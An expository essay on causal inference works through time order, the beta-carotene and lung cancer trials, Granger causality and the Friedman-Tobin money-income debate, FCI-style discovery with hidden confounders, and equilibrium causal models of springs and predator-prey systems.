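| Other people who exercise | 45% |
| Reddit users who exercise | 32% |
| Other people who exercise | 41% |
| Overweight people who use Reddit | 14% |
| Other people who use Reddit | 14% |

Weight and Reddit use are each correlated with exercise but not with each other. Since Reddit use is correlated with exercise, either one affects the other or they have a common cause. In each case, if exercise affected weight, Reddit use would also be correlated with weight through exercise. It isn't, so exercise does not affect weight. By the same argument, exercise does not affect Reddit use. If there are no hidden common causes, the only remaining explanation is that weight and Reddit use both affect exercise.

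The two causes should then become correlated among people with the same exercise habits, as the coins did once we had heard the bell. Among people who exercise, 6% of those who are overweight use Reddit, compared with 12% of those who are not.

This argument assumes the causal Markov condition. It also assumes faithfulness, so the equal shares of 14% cannot result from two effects that cancel. The graph must have no cycles, the sample must be large enough to distinguish independence from a weak correlation, and the way people got into the survey must not depend on the variables in it. The positive conclusion also requires that there are no hidden common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same pattern could arise if one hidden variable affected both weight and exercise and another affected both exercise and Reddit use. The negative conclusion, that exercise affects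 neither weight nor Reddit use, does not need the assumption about hidden causes, because the argument for it already allowed for a common cause.

With a fourth variable, we can sometimes conclude that one variable affects another even when there might be hidden common causes. Suppose the survey also asked about sore muscles. Weight and Reddit use are both correlated with soreness, but neither is correlated with it among people who exercise equally. If soreness affected exercise, or a hidden variable affected both, then exercise would be a common effect, and weight and soreness would be correlated among people who exercise equally. Since they aren't, exercise must affect soreness, and no hidden common cause contributes to the correlation between them.

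The same kind of reasoning applies to the barometer. Suppose a caretaker carries it up a tower, where the pressure is lower, on some mornings chosen without regard to the weather. His trips make the barometer fall, but storms are no more frequent on those days. The trips and the storms are both correlated with the barometer but independent of each other, so the barometer does not affect storms. The storm does not affect the barometer either, because the barometer falls first. The barometer's fall and the storm must therefore have a common cause, even if we don't know what it is. We used time order only to rule out an effect of the storm on the barometer, and needed the caretaker's trips to rule out the reverse.

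### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

Beta-carotene is a pigment in fruit and vegetables that the body can turn into vitamin A. Research on whether it prevents lung cancer began with a Norwegian study by Bjelke, published in 1975. Men filled in a questionnaire about their diets in 1967, and the researchers looked them up in the national cancer registry in 1973. Of the 2,642 men with a low intake of vitamin A, 14 had developed one of the types of lung cancer that the analysis counted, compared with 5 of the 5,636 others. Low intake preceded the cancer and was associated with about six times the risk, so Suppes used it as an example of a prima facie cause. He thought the result too fragile to justify telling heavy smokers to eat lots of carrots, and called for further investigation.

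Later research seemed to support it. According to *Diet, smoking and lung cancer*, this research traced the association to beta-carotene and related pigments rather than to vitamin A already present in food. Two large randomised trials then gave supplements to people at high risk.

The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study (ATBC) enrolled 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 in southwestern Finland. It randomly assigned them to 20 mg of beta-carotene a day, vitamin E, both, or a placebo, and followed them for five to eight years, during which 876 new cases of lung cancer occurred. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports that the men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 36%. Their overall mortality was 8% higher.

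Omenn, Goodman and colleagues (1996) recall in *Risk Factors for Lung Cancer and for Intervention Effects in CARET* that people who were confident in the evidence from diets largely dismissed the Finnish result. Their own Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET) gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers in the United States either a placebo or a daily combination of 30 mg of beta-carotene and 25,000 units of vitamin A. They stopped the supplements 21 months early. Lung cancer was 28% more common in the group that took the supplements (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%), and deaths were 17% more common.

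CARET also took blood from participants before the supplements began, so it is possible to compare observing beta-carotene with setting it in a single group of people:

| Comparison in CARET | Lung cancers | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Above v. below median beta-carotene at the start, placebo group | 45 v. 64 | 0.69 |
| Above v. below median beta-carotene at the start, supplement group | 68 v. 98 | 0.69 |
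| Supplements v. placebo | 229 v. 159 | 1.28 |

People who already had a lot of beta-carotene in their blood later had 31% less lung cancer, as the earlier studies would have predicted, but people who got more of it from the trial had 28% more. The beta-carotene came before the cancer in both comparisons.

The trials show that the association in the earlier studies was a bad guide to what supplements would do for smokers. Confounding is a natural explanation, and the two obvious candidates are smoking and eating vegetables. Smokers tend to eat less fruit and fewer vegetables, and *Diet, smoking and lung cancer* suggests that researchers may not have allowed for smoking adequately, which is the problem of the second barometer. *Phytochemicals in Cancer Treatment and Cancer Prevention* reviews such studies and reports that the associations appeared only in current smokers, not in former smokers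 or people who had never smoked. We would expect this if beta-carotene were partly a sign of how heavily someone smokes, though a nutrient that protected against smoke might produce the same pattern. Vegetables also contain many other substances, and if one of those is protective, eating vegetables is a common cause of high beta-carotene and low cancer risk.

But the trials do not prove that either explanation is right, or that the whole association was due to confounding. They tested much larger amounts of beta-carotene than people in the cohorts normally got from food. *Associations of Dietary Intakes of Carotenoids and Vitamin A* puts normal intake from food at under 3 mg a day, a tenth of the dose in CARET, and Omenn and colleagues found that their supplements raised beta-carotene in the blood twelvefold. A substance could be mildly protective at the levels found in carrots and harmful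 to smokers at ten times the dose, so testing the effect of ordinary amounts would require a trial that randomised them. *Blood concentrations of carotenoids and retinol and lung cancer risk* mentions that high doses of beta-carotene may promote oxidation in the lungs of heavy smokers, which could explain the harm. The trials also lasted only a few years, whereas diets last for decades. And CARET could not separate the effects of beta-carotene and vitamin A, although the Finnish trial, which gave beta-carotene without vitamin A, makes it unlikely that vitamin A caused all of the harm.

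In case-control studies of diet and cancer, people who already have cancer report what they used to eat, so illness may affect their answers. In cohort studies, researchers record people's diets first and then track who develops cancer. *Association of Dietary Vitamin A and β-Carotene Intake* pooled both kinds and found that people with the highest intake of beta-carotene had 38% less lung cancer than those with the lowest in case-control studies, but only 13% less in cohort studies. Recording diets before anyone fell ill probably removed some of the bias, but it could not remove the bias from heavy smokers who had been eating badly since long before the study began.

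### Whether careful users of time order are immune

Defenders of time order can reply that nobody careful would infer a cause from order alone. Suppes also requires that no earlier event screens off the effect from the supposed cause, and both Pearl's theorem and Stern's tests assume that the variables include all the relevant common causes. Under these conditions, the barometer does not count as a cause of storms.

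Time order can establish causation when combined with further conditions, such as the absence of common causes, but the order of events doesn't show whether those conditions hold. Two people could have the same records of barometer readings and storms, each timed to the second. One assumes there are no common causes and concludes that falling barometer readings cause storms. The other suspects a common cause and draws no conclusion. They already agree about the order of every event, so more information about order couldn't settle their disagreement. They would need to measure the air pressure, or change the barometer's reading, at random or by carrying it up a tower, and see whether storms follow.

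A common cause must happen before both of its effects, so dates narrow the search for one. Dates also settle the direction of causation once someone has shown that there is no common cause. But countless irrelevant events also happened earlier, so an early date isn't enough to identify a common cause. The researchers who studied beta-carotene knew to worry about smoking as a common cause, had measured it, and had the order of events right. They still needed a trial that randomly assigned 18,314 people to learn that the supplements they had hoped would prevent cancer were followed by more of it.

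## When one time series predicts another

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as monthly income or daily temperature. When two series cover the same period, each has values before and after those of the other, so neither series as a whole comes first. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed testing instead whether the past of one series improves predictions of the other. This test is much harder to pass than coming first, but a series can pass it without influencing the other if a hidden common cause affects both.

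### Granger's definition and the regression test

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, assumes that the future cannot cause the past and defines causation by prediction. Let U be all the information in the universe before time t, and U − X the same information without the series X. Then X Granger-causes Y if

Var(Y(t) | U) < Var(Y(t) | U − X),

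where each side is the variance of the error in the best prediction of Y(t) from that information. In other words, the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond everything else in the past.

Granger calls the use of U "completely unreal". In practice, he replaces it with a chosen set of recorded series and considers only linear predictions. For two series, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describe the usual test, which compares two regressions:

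- Y(t) = α₁Y(t−1) + … + α_Q Y(t−Q) + error
- Y(t) = α₁Y(t−1) + … + α_Q Y(t−Q) + β₁X(t−1) + … + β_Q X(t−Q) + error

Here Q is the number of past values that the researcher includes. If RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors in the two regressions, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the second regression, the test statistic is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/Q] / [RSS₂/(n − k)].

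F is usually around 1 if X's past is useless, and a much larger value is evidence that it helps.

Including Y's own past makes this test better than looking at which variable moved first. Cagan (1989) gives an example in *Money-Income Causality*. Suppose income affects the amount of money in the same month, money has no effect on income, and income tends to stay high or low for a while. A month with a lot of money will then tend to come before a month of high income. Adding money to the first regression does not improve the prediction, because money was only a sign of that month's income, which the regression already includes. Someone who judged by time order alone might wrongly conclude that money raises income. Granger's definition also allows each series to cause the other, which he calls feedback.

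### Two towns and a cold front

Suppose cold weather takes one day to travel from the coast to a western town and another day to reach an eastern town. Z(t) is how cold it is at the coast on day t, and X(t) and Y(t) are electricity use in the western and eastern towns, all measured relative to normal:

- X(t) = Z(t−1) + v(t)
- Y(t) = Z(t−2) + u(t)

Z is white noise with variance 1, so one day's weather doesn't help predict the next day's. The noise terms v and u have variance 0.25 and are independent of everything else. Neither town affects the other.

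Yesterday's use in the western town, X(t−1) = Z(t−2) + v(t−1), includes the same cold weather as today's use in the eastern town, Y(t), so their covariance is 1. Since X has variance 1.25, the regression coefficient is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Without X, the best prediction of Y(t) is zero, because Y's past carries no information about today's weather, and the error variance is 1.25. Adding X(t−1) reduces the error variance to 1.25 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.45.

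With 200 days of records, F would be about 350, and anything above 3.9 would be significant at the 5% level. Past use in the eastern town does not help predict use in the western town, because the cold reaches the east later. The test therefore seems to show influence only from west to east.

| Western use yesterday | Expected eastern use today | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 0 | 1.25 |
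| Observed to be 2 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| Set to 2 | 0 | 1.25 |

If the western town switched on all its heaters to raise its use to 2, nothing would change in the east, because X does not appear in the equation for Y.

### Tobin's model of passive money

Economists long debated a real case of this kind. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found that the money supply expanded and contracted before income did, and argued that money was largely responsible for the changes in income. James Tobin replied in 1970 with *Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?*, which compares two model economies. In *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, Hammond (1996) calls this Friedman's most famous dispute with another economist about what his timing evidence showed about causes.

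In the first model, money has no effect on income, and the authorities supply as much money as people want to hold. Cagan explains that people want more money when their incomes rise, because they spend more, and when their financial wealth rises. In a business expansion, tax revenue grows and the government reduces its bond issues by more than corporations increase theirs. The effect on financial wealth reduces the demand for money by more than higher spending increases it, and the supply follows demand. Money therefore turns down before income does, which makes it look as if a shortage of money caused the recession.

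A simplified calculation shows where the lead comes from. Suppose income follows a smooth four-year cycle, and people's bond holdings grow more slowly than normal whenever income is above normal. Bond holdings then peak, relative to their trend, as income rises through its normal level, a year before income peaks. If bonds and income cause equally large swings in the demand for money, money peaks halfway between the two peaks, six months before income. The growth rate of money peaks a year before its level, so money growth leads income by 18 months.

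Some of that lead comes from comparing a rate of change with a level. Even if money and income peaked together, the growth of money would peak a year before income. Cagan warns that rates of change can mislead in this way, though he thinks carefully examining the data can uncover the problem.

Tobin's second model follows Friedman's theory. In it, changes in money cause changes in income, and the demand for money depends only on permanent income, roughly what people expect to earn in the long run. If people revise that expectation by a fifth of any change in current income, then after a 1% increase in money, current income must rise by about 5% before they are willing to hold the extra money. Income therefore responds almost at once, so money leads it by only a short time.

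At a conference in 1969, Tobin said that the model in which money has no effect matched Friedman and Schwartz's summary of the timing precisely, while the model in which money drives income did not. He concluded that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever".

According to Cagan, Friedman replied that the result depends on a peculiar demand for money. Cagan agrees, and adds that the model would not produce the lead when the government's deficit is small, as it was for most of American history. Tobin reports another response, that Friedman knew better than to think timing had anything to do with causation. Tobin says that if this is so, all the pages on timing are irrelevant detail.

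The objection about the demand for money is a good reason to doubt that Tobin's first model describes the American economy. But a lead still does not prove influence, because there is a possible economy in which passive money leads income. Cagan has a better argument for Friedman's conclusion. When the United States had a banking panic in 1914, an earlier law let banks issue emergency notes. The money stock did not fall much, and no severe contraction followed. Comparing this panic with those in which money collapsed is useful even though the panic came first every time.

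Granger's test did not settle the argument either. HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* reports that Christopher Sims found in 1972 that money Granger-caused income but not the reverse, which supported Friedman. In 1980 Sims added prices and interest rates, and in the postwar data the interest rate then accounted for most of the effect he had attributed to money. Even this does not show that monetary policy was unimportant. Cagan mentions the explanation that if the central bank targets interest rates and lets the money supply adjust, its policy affects output but shows up in the interest rate.

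A variable can also influence another without Granger-causing it. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* extends Tobin's argument to models in which money helps to stabilise output but does not help to predict it. Butler and colleagues give a pair of equations without noise in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X. Two successive values of Y are enough to work out X, so Y's past already predicts Y perfectly, and X's past cannot improve the prediction.

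### Anticipation

The economist Nicholas Kaldor, another critic of Friedman, supposedly announced that he had discovered the cause of Christmas after noticing that the money supply surges in December and declines in January. People take out cash because Christmas is coming, so the money supply rises before the event that explains the rise.

People act on an expectation they already have, and the calendar is a common cause of that expectation and the festival, so the causation does not run backward. Granger's test can deal with Christmas if the regression goes back a full year, because past Christmases are enough to predict the next one. It has more trouble with irregular events. If a company's share price rises while the company is secretly negotiating a takeover, the price helps to predict the announcement, but pushing the price up would not necessarily produce a takeover.

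Cagan accepts that asset prices can move before the events that cause them, but doubts that anticipation explains why money leads income. Forecasts are too inaccurate to produce long leads. Central banks rarely act on forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead, and they often try to offset what they foresee. A central bank that expanded the money supply whenever it expected a recession would make it look as if more money reduced output.

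### The requirement of all relevant information

Granger could reply that the two towns pass his test but do not satisfy his definition, because U includes the weather at the coast. Once we know Z(t−2), the error variance in predicting Y(t) is 0.25 whether or not we also use X, so X does not Granger-cause Y. Granger warns that a missing third series can produce "spurious causality", and recommends widening the set of data when an example gives a silly answer.

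This is a good defence of the definition, but to apply it a researcher has to know that the recorded series include everything relevant. That brings back the assumption of no hidden common causes, which we cannot check from the two towns' records. Suppose that western use really did affect eastern use the next day, according to Y(t) = 0.8X(t−1) + w(t), where X is white noise with variance 1.25 and w is independent noise with variance 0.45. Y would still have variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with X(t−1). If all the noise is Gaussian, this model and the original one give exactly the same probabilities for every possible record. But in this model, setting western use to 2 would raise expected eastern use the next day to 1.6.

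As with the second barometer, a rough record of the common cause does not stop western use from helping to predict eastern use. If a coastal weather station measured Z with an error variance of 0.25, adding western use to its readings would still reduce the error variance in predicting eastern use from 0.45 to 0.36. Granger considers a similar case, with two noisy copies of a hidden series, and states that neither copy is a cause when both are in the set. But by his definition each copy is a cause, because leaving out either one makes the prediction worse.

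Taken literally, "all the information" also creates the opposite problem of missing a real cause. If X influences Y but the universe also contains an exact copy of X, such as the readings of a second meter, removing X does not make the prediction worse, because the copy remains. X therefore does not count as a cause.

Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, conclude that Granger causality is "not really about causality, but about prediction". They define causal effects using potential outcomes, which are the values that a variable would take under different actions. The effect of choosing action a rather than a′ at time t is

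Y(t+h) if the action is a − Y(t+h) if the action is a′,

where h is how much later we look at the outcome. Only one of these values ever occurs. The effect includes any changes that the action makes to later actions, so the effect of raising interest rates today would include the central bank's own response to what happens next.

The paper then discusses when this effect, on average, equals the difference between the prediction for occasions when the action was a and the prediction for occasions when it was a′. This depends on how the actions came about. A typical sufficient condition is that, given the recorded past, the action is independent of the potential outcomes, as it would be if someone chose it by tossing a coin. The western town's electricity use does not meet this condition, because the unrecorded cold affects both that use and later use in the east. The two predictions therefore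 differ by 0.8 for each unit of western use, even though the causal effect is zero.

### Methods that allow for hidden causes

Butler and colleagues list nine representative methods for finding causes in time series, seven of which assume no hidden common causes. The best-known approach without this assumption is the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, which Peter Spirtes and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. It begins by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection if the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It orients the remaining connections using patterns like the one for weight, Reddit use and exercise, where two independent variables are both correlated with a third.

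*Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) explains the marks in the resulting graph. A → B means A causes B, perhaps indirectly. A ↔ B means they have a hidden common cause. A circle at one end of a connection means the mark there differs among the possible graphs, so the data don't determine it.

The tsFCI algorithm adapts FCI to time series by treating each variable at each time within a window as a separate node. It uses time order to orient some connections and assumes that the causal relations stay the same over time (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020, *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*). A later version, SVAR-FCI, also uses this assumption to remove connections. According to *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), SVAR-FCI also allows for influences within a single time step, which tsFCI ignores.

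With enough data from the two towns, tsFCI would leave a connection between X(t−1) and Y(t), because no other recorded variable makes them independent. It would put an arrowhead at Y(t), which comes later and so cannot cause X(t−1), and a circle at X(t−1), because western use might affect eastern use or they might have a hidden common cause. This result is correct, but it doesn't settle whether western use affects eastern use.

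A third variable could help, as the caretaker's trips did with the barometer. If local holidays change western use but eastern use is no different the next day, the algorithm can replace the circle with an arrowhead, which indicates a hidden common cause. An earlier value of the same series can also serve as the third variable. If western use depended partly on the previous day's use, X(t−2) would affect X(t−1) but be independent of Y(t), which would again indicate a hidden common cause.

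Strong persistence within time series adds variation that hides the connections between them. Gerhardus and Runge simulated three series in which each value kept 90% of the previous one, with a hidden common cause behind two of them. With 500 time steps, SVAR-FCI usually missed the connection produced by the common cause. It also missed a real influence with a delay of one step and drew a false one with a delay of two. Their own method, LPCMCI, misses far fewer connections because it controls for the causes it has already found, which removes some of this variation.

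Even a correct graph can leave out information about common causes. Butler and colleagues point out that a double-headed arrow does not identify the common cause. An ordinary arrow does not rule one out either. *FoundCause* (2026) explains that if X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both, the correct FCI output is X → Y. The arrow gives the correct direction, but the whole correlation should not be used to estimate the size of the effect, because the hidden variable contributes to it. Gerhardus and Runge also note that when some variables are hidden, a longer time window can remove connections that were present in a shorter one, even with unlimited data.

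*FoundCause* also tests how well three methods identify pairs with a hidden common cause, on benchmarks that do not appear to be time series. The scores account for both missed pairs and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. With a random 15% of the variables hidden, FCI scored 0.064, and the newer FoundCause and CDFM scored 0.087 and 0.052. The test slightly understates FCI's performance because it includes pairs that FCI correctly joins with an ordinary arrow. Still, none of the three reliably found hidden common causes in these tests. Another approach is to get better data. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the differences that interventions produce to separate influence from hidden common causes.

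### Recording too slowly

Time order is also less useful if causes act faster than we record them. Suppose X affects Y exactly one day later, but we record both only every second day. If X is white noise, the records will show no connection, because we never record the value of X that affected each recorded value of Y.

If X is persistent and both series are recorded only every second day, X and Y can appear connected on the same day even though X affects Y a day later. Suppose each day's X is 0.8 times the previous day's plus independent noise, and Y copies X a day later. Given the earlier records, knowing today's X reduces the error variance in predicting today's Y by 39%. Knowing today's Y improves the prediction of today's X by the same percentage, so this same-day connection doesn't show which series affects the other. Granger calls this apparent instantaneous causality and suggests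 that in economics it would often disappear if people recorded the variables more frequently.

*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei that adding up values over time can make one-way causation look like two-way causation. If we record two-day totals of the same X and Y for long enough, Y's past totals reduce the error variance in predicting X's next total by about 11%, although Y has no influence on X. They help because they show how much of X's latest total came from the second day, which is the better guide to X's next total.

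*Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) finds that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and the window length. Recording less often can help by smoothing out irrelevant fluctuations. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) takes slow sampling into account when working out the graph. Several graphs often remain equally possible, because different fast processes can produce the same slow records.

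In the extreme case, a system settles completely between one record and the next. The records then contain only equilibrium values, so they can't be used to tell which quantity changed first.

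## Causal graphs for systems at equilibrium

A system that always reaches equilibrium before anyone measures it can still have a causal graph. Mooij and colleagues derive one from differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change in any state of the system.

A small version of their row of masses and springs is enough to follow the derivation. Two masses sit between walls 3 units apart. Three equal springs, each 1 unit long when relaxed, connect the left wall to the left mass, the masses to each other, and the right mass to the right wall. Friction damps the motion. Q1 and Q2 are the distances of the left and right masses from the left wall.

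### From differential equations to structural equations

The derivation starts with one differential equation for each variable, of the form

rate of change of X = f(direct causes of X),

where X can be among its own direct causes. A mass needs two numbers, because its next movement depends on both its position and its momentum. Mooij and colleagues therefore treat the position and momentum of a mass as a single variable with two parts. Momentum determines how fast the position changes, and forces determine how fast the momentum changes.

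A spring pulls with a force of k times its stretch. The middle spring pulls the left mass to the right with force k(Q2 − Q1 − 1), and the spring on the left wall pulls it back with force k(Q1 − 1). Combining these, and doing the same for the right mass, gives:

- Rate of change of left momentum = k(Q2 − 2Q1) − friction
- Rate of change of right momentum = k(3 + Q1 − 2Q2) − friction

Now suppose someone wants to hold the left mass at 1.5. Mooij and colleagues model a sustained intervention as feedback. They add a term κ(1.5 − Q1), which pushes the mass towards 1.5 whenever it is somewhere else. For a mass, this is like attaching an extra spring of stiffness κ to a peg at 1.5. A weak spring only shifts the mass part of the way, so they let κ grow without limit:

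| Feedback strength κ, as a multiple of k | Left mass rests at | Right mass rests at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 1.493 | 2.246 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 2.25 |

In the limit, the ordinary springs no longer affect the left mass. We can then replace its differential equation with one that starts it at 1.5 and sets its rate of change to zero. The equation for the right mass stays the same. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into the left mass, as any intervention does.

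The method works only if the system settles. Mooij and colleagues call a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and approaches it from every starting point. To get structural equations, they require the system to be stable whenever all the variables except one are held fixed, at any values. Here, if either mass is held in place, the other must come to rest at the same point wherever it starts. Friction ensures this, and without it the free mass would oscillate forever. Mooij and colleagues exclude interventions that fix a mass's position but give it nonzero momentum, since these are physically impossible.

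At equilibrium all the rates of change are zero. The masses have stopped moving, so there is no friction either. Dividing by k leaves two equations:

- Left mass: 0 = Q2 − 2Q1
- Right mass: 0 = 3 + Q1 − 2Q2

Together the two equations give Q1 = 1 and Q2 = 2. We can solve them without the labels "left mass" and "right mass", but we need the labels to predict the effect of an intervention. If someone holds the left mass at 1.5, we replace the left mass's equation with Q1 = 1.5 and keep the other one, which gives Q2 = 2.25. If we replaced the right mass's equation by mistake, the remaining equation would give Q2 = 3, which would put the right mass against the wall.

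Algebra alone doesn't rule out this mistake. The left-hand side of each differential equation showed which variable the equation was for. Setting all the rates to zero removes this information, so Mooij and colleagues label each equation with its variable.

The last step is to solve each equation for the variable in its label:

- Q1 = Q2/2
- Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2

These are structural equations, in which the variable on the left replaces the label. Each mass rests halfway between its neighbours, counting the walls at 0 and 3 as neighbours. If someone holds the right mass at 2.4, the left mass moves from 1 to 1.2.

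Mooij and colleagues prove that intervening on the differential equations and then deriving structural equations gives the same model as deriving the structural equations first and then intervening on those. If the system settles under the intervention, the model's solution is the state in which it settles. This justifies calling the structural equations causal. The experimenter can ignore momentum and friction and still predict where the masses will end up.

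For a longer row with unequal springs, the structural equation for mass i is

Qᵢ = [kᵢ(Qᵢ₊₁ − lᵢ) + kᵢ₋₁(Qᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ₋₁)] / (kᵢ + kᵢ₋₁),

where kᵢ and lᵢ are the stiffness and relaxed length of the spring to its right. (The paper has kᵢ₊₁ in the denominator, which is a misprint.) The mass rests at a weighted average of the two positions that would leave one of its springs relaxed, and the stiffer spring gets more weight. If we make the middle spring in our example three times as stiff as the others, the undisturbed masses still rest at 1 and 2, but holding the right mass at 2.4 now moves the left one to 1.3 instead of 1.2.

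### Holding a mass or letting it go

The derivation assumes that someone who moves the left mass to 1.5 keeps it there. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, distinguish between changing a variable's starting value and replacing the equation for its rate of change. Moving the mass and letting it go changes only the starting value. Holding it at 1.5 means setting its starting value to 1.5 and its rate of change to zero.

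To compare the results, suppose the masses move through thick oil, so that the speed of each is proportional to the force on it. Suppose also that a mass with fixed neighbours covers 63% of the remaining distance to its resting place every second. The right mass then moves as follows:

| Time after the left mass moves to 1.5 | Right mass, if someone holds the left mass | Right mass, if they let it go |
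|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 | 2 |
| 1 second | 2.158 | 2.096 |
| 2 seconds | 2.216 | 2.080 |
| 5 seconds | 2.248 | 2.020 |
| Eventually | 2.25 | 2 |

The momentary intervention affects the right mass only temporarily. Under the stability condition, the system reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point, so changing the starting point can't change where it ends up. Someone who used the equilibrium graph to predict the result of a brief push would wrongly expect the right mass to come to rest at 2.25.

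Peters and colleagues prefer to model the whole course of events because they are interested in data from different times. They say the equilibrium approach may be particularly useful to someone who cares mainly about where a system settles, and that by design it leaves out differences between interventions that lead to the same equilibrium. For example, whether someone moved the left mass to 1.5 abruptly or gradually, the right mass would come to rest at 2.25 as long as the left mass stayed there.

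Mooij and colleagues similarly consider a dynamic model the natural choice for time series. They consider an equilibrium model more natural if the system settles too fast for the available measurements to track, or if there is only one snapshot of it.

### Arrows in both directions

The equilibrium graph has arrows in both directions between the masses, because each mass's structural equation contains the position of the other mass. The arrow from the left mass to the right summarises an experiment in which someone holds the left mass at various positions and records where the right mass comes to rest. The other arrow summarises the same experiment with the masses swapped.

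If someone moves either mass and holds it, the other moves afterwards, so the cause still changes before the effect in each experiment. But the order depends on which mass the experimenter moves, so a graph that predicts the results of both experiments can't be a record of which mass moved first. When the masses are at rest, neither resting position comes before the other.

Mooij's two co-authors later repeated this argument in a textbook, in reply to the view that part of causal inference becomes unnecessary once we specify the exact time each variable refers to. They say this view gets support from physics, where people can usually assign each measurement to a point in space and time, but argue that even there some variables describe an equilibrium rather than an observation at a well-defined time. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* likewise calls it "too restrictive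 for many purposes" to treat every variable as a measurement at a particular time. It adds that the 2013 derivation needs fairly restrictive conditions.

People had used structural equations with cycles long before 2013. A common interpretation was that they are rules for computing the variables' values at each step from their values at the previous step, and that the equilibrium is whatever these values converge to. The two masses would fit this interpretation, because the steps lead to 1 and 2 from any starting point. But masses don't move in such steps, and in other systems the steps can give the wrong answer.

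Prices and quantities are a standard example of a cycle. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, point out that each can depend on the other, although the underlying process has no cycles over time. Suppose the structural equations are

- Price = 9 − 2 × quantity
- Quantity = price

The only solution is a price of 3 and a quantity of 3. If the price starts at 4 and the quantity at 3, and both are updated repeatedly, the price goes 3, 1, 3, 7, 3, −5, in growing swings. But if each moves continuously towards the value that its equation gives, at a rate proportional to the distance, both settle at 3. The structural equations are the same in both cases. Mooij and colleagues avoid the problem by deriving the equations from the real dynamics, instead of treating the equations as a description of how the system moves.

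Very different dynamics can therefore have the same equilibrium graph. Heavier masses would take longer to settle, thinner oil would let them swing back and forth first, and making all three springs twice as stiff would speed up the motion. None of these changes would affect the equations Q1 = Q2/2 and Q2 = (Q1 + 3)/2. So the structural equations don't determine how the masses move or how long they take to settle.

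### Rabbits and wolves

The standard model of rabbits and wolves, which never settles, is called the Lotka-Volterra model. Let R and W be the numbers of rabbits and wolves, in suitable units. With the rates that Peters and colleagues use in their own example of the model, the equations are:

- Rate of change of R = R(0.1 − 0.05W)
- Rate of change of W = W(0.05R − 0.05)

Both rates are zero if there are no animals, or if R = 1 and W = 2. If the numbers start anywhere else, with some of each animal, they cycle forever. Starting from R = 1 and W = 1.5, the rabbits vary between about 0.66 and 1.44 and the wolves between 1.5 and 2.6. A different starting point leads to a larger or smaller cycle.

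One might hope that an intervention would stop the cycling. Mooij and colleagues imagine keeping the number of wolves constant by killing any excess and bringing in new ones from a reserve when there are too few. The growth rate of the rabbit population is then constant too:

| Wolves held at | Growth rate of rabbits | Rabbits in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5% | Die out |
| 2 | 0% | Stay at their starting number |
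| 1 | +5% | Increase without limit |

Mooij and colleagues write that the rabbits die out unless the number of wolves is exactly the critical value, which is 2 here. But they die out only if there are more than 2 wolves. With fewer, the rabbits multiply without limit and the system never settles. The derivation therefore fails for a wider range of interventions than the paper suggests.

The labelled equation for rabbits is 0 = R(0.1 − 0.05W). Solving it for R gives R = 0 if W is anything other than 2, and any number if W = 2. Someone who used this solution as a structural equation would wrongly predict that removing most of the wolves makes the rabbits go extinct. At the only positive equilibrium, the bracket is zero, so the equation labelled for rabbits determines the number of wolves and not the number of rabbits. This mismatch also matters for Herbert Simon's older method of causal ordering.

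Nothing in the model makes a population limit itself. Mooij and colleagues observe that their stability condition requires every variable to appear in its own equilibrium equation, since otherwise its value would be undetermined. The left mass meets this requirement because its position affects the forces on it. The number of rabbits also appears in its own equation, but only as a multiplier, so the growth rate per rabbit does not depend on how many rabbits there are.

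Suppose instead that both species suffer from crowding, and that the growth rate per animal is proportional to 4 − R − W for rabbits and to R − 1 − W for wolves. If both species are present at the start, they settle at R = 2.5 and W = 1.5. Holding the wolves at 2 brings the rabbits down to 2, and holding the rabbits at 3 brings the wolves up to 2. If we exclude starting points where one species is absent, this version has an equilibrium graph with arrows in both directions, like the one for the masses. The derivation therefore fails for the standard model because that model has no crowding, not because it has feedback between predators and prey.

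### Random starting points and several equilibria

The 2013 derivation has no randomness in it, and it assumes that each intervention leads to a single equilibrium. Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, drop both restrictions. They allow random starting values, random constants such as the lengths of the springs, and random disturbances, as long as each disturbance eventually settles at some value. (Noise that never settles raises further problems.)

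They also avoid solving each equation for its own variable. If the equilibrium equation for X is 0 = F, they add X to both sides and use X = X + F as the structural equation. This keeps the equation labelled as the one for X, and it works even if F = 0 has several solutions for X or none. They then prove that whenever the system settles, it settles at a solution of these structural equations, and that interventions still work in the same way.

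The converse is weaker. If the intervened variables stay constant, every solution is the end of some possible course of events, but the only such course may be one that starts at the solution and stays there. One rabbit unit and two wolf units are a solution of this kind, because the populations never reach these numbers from any other starting point.

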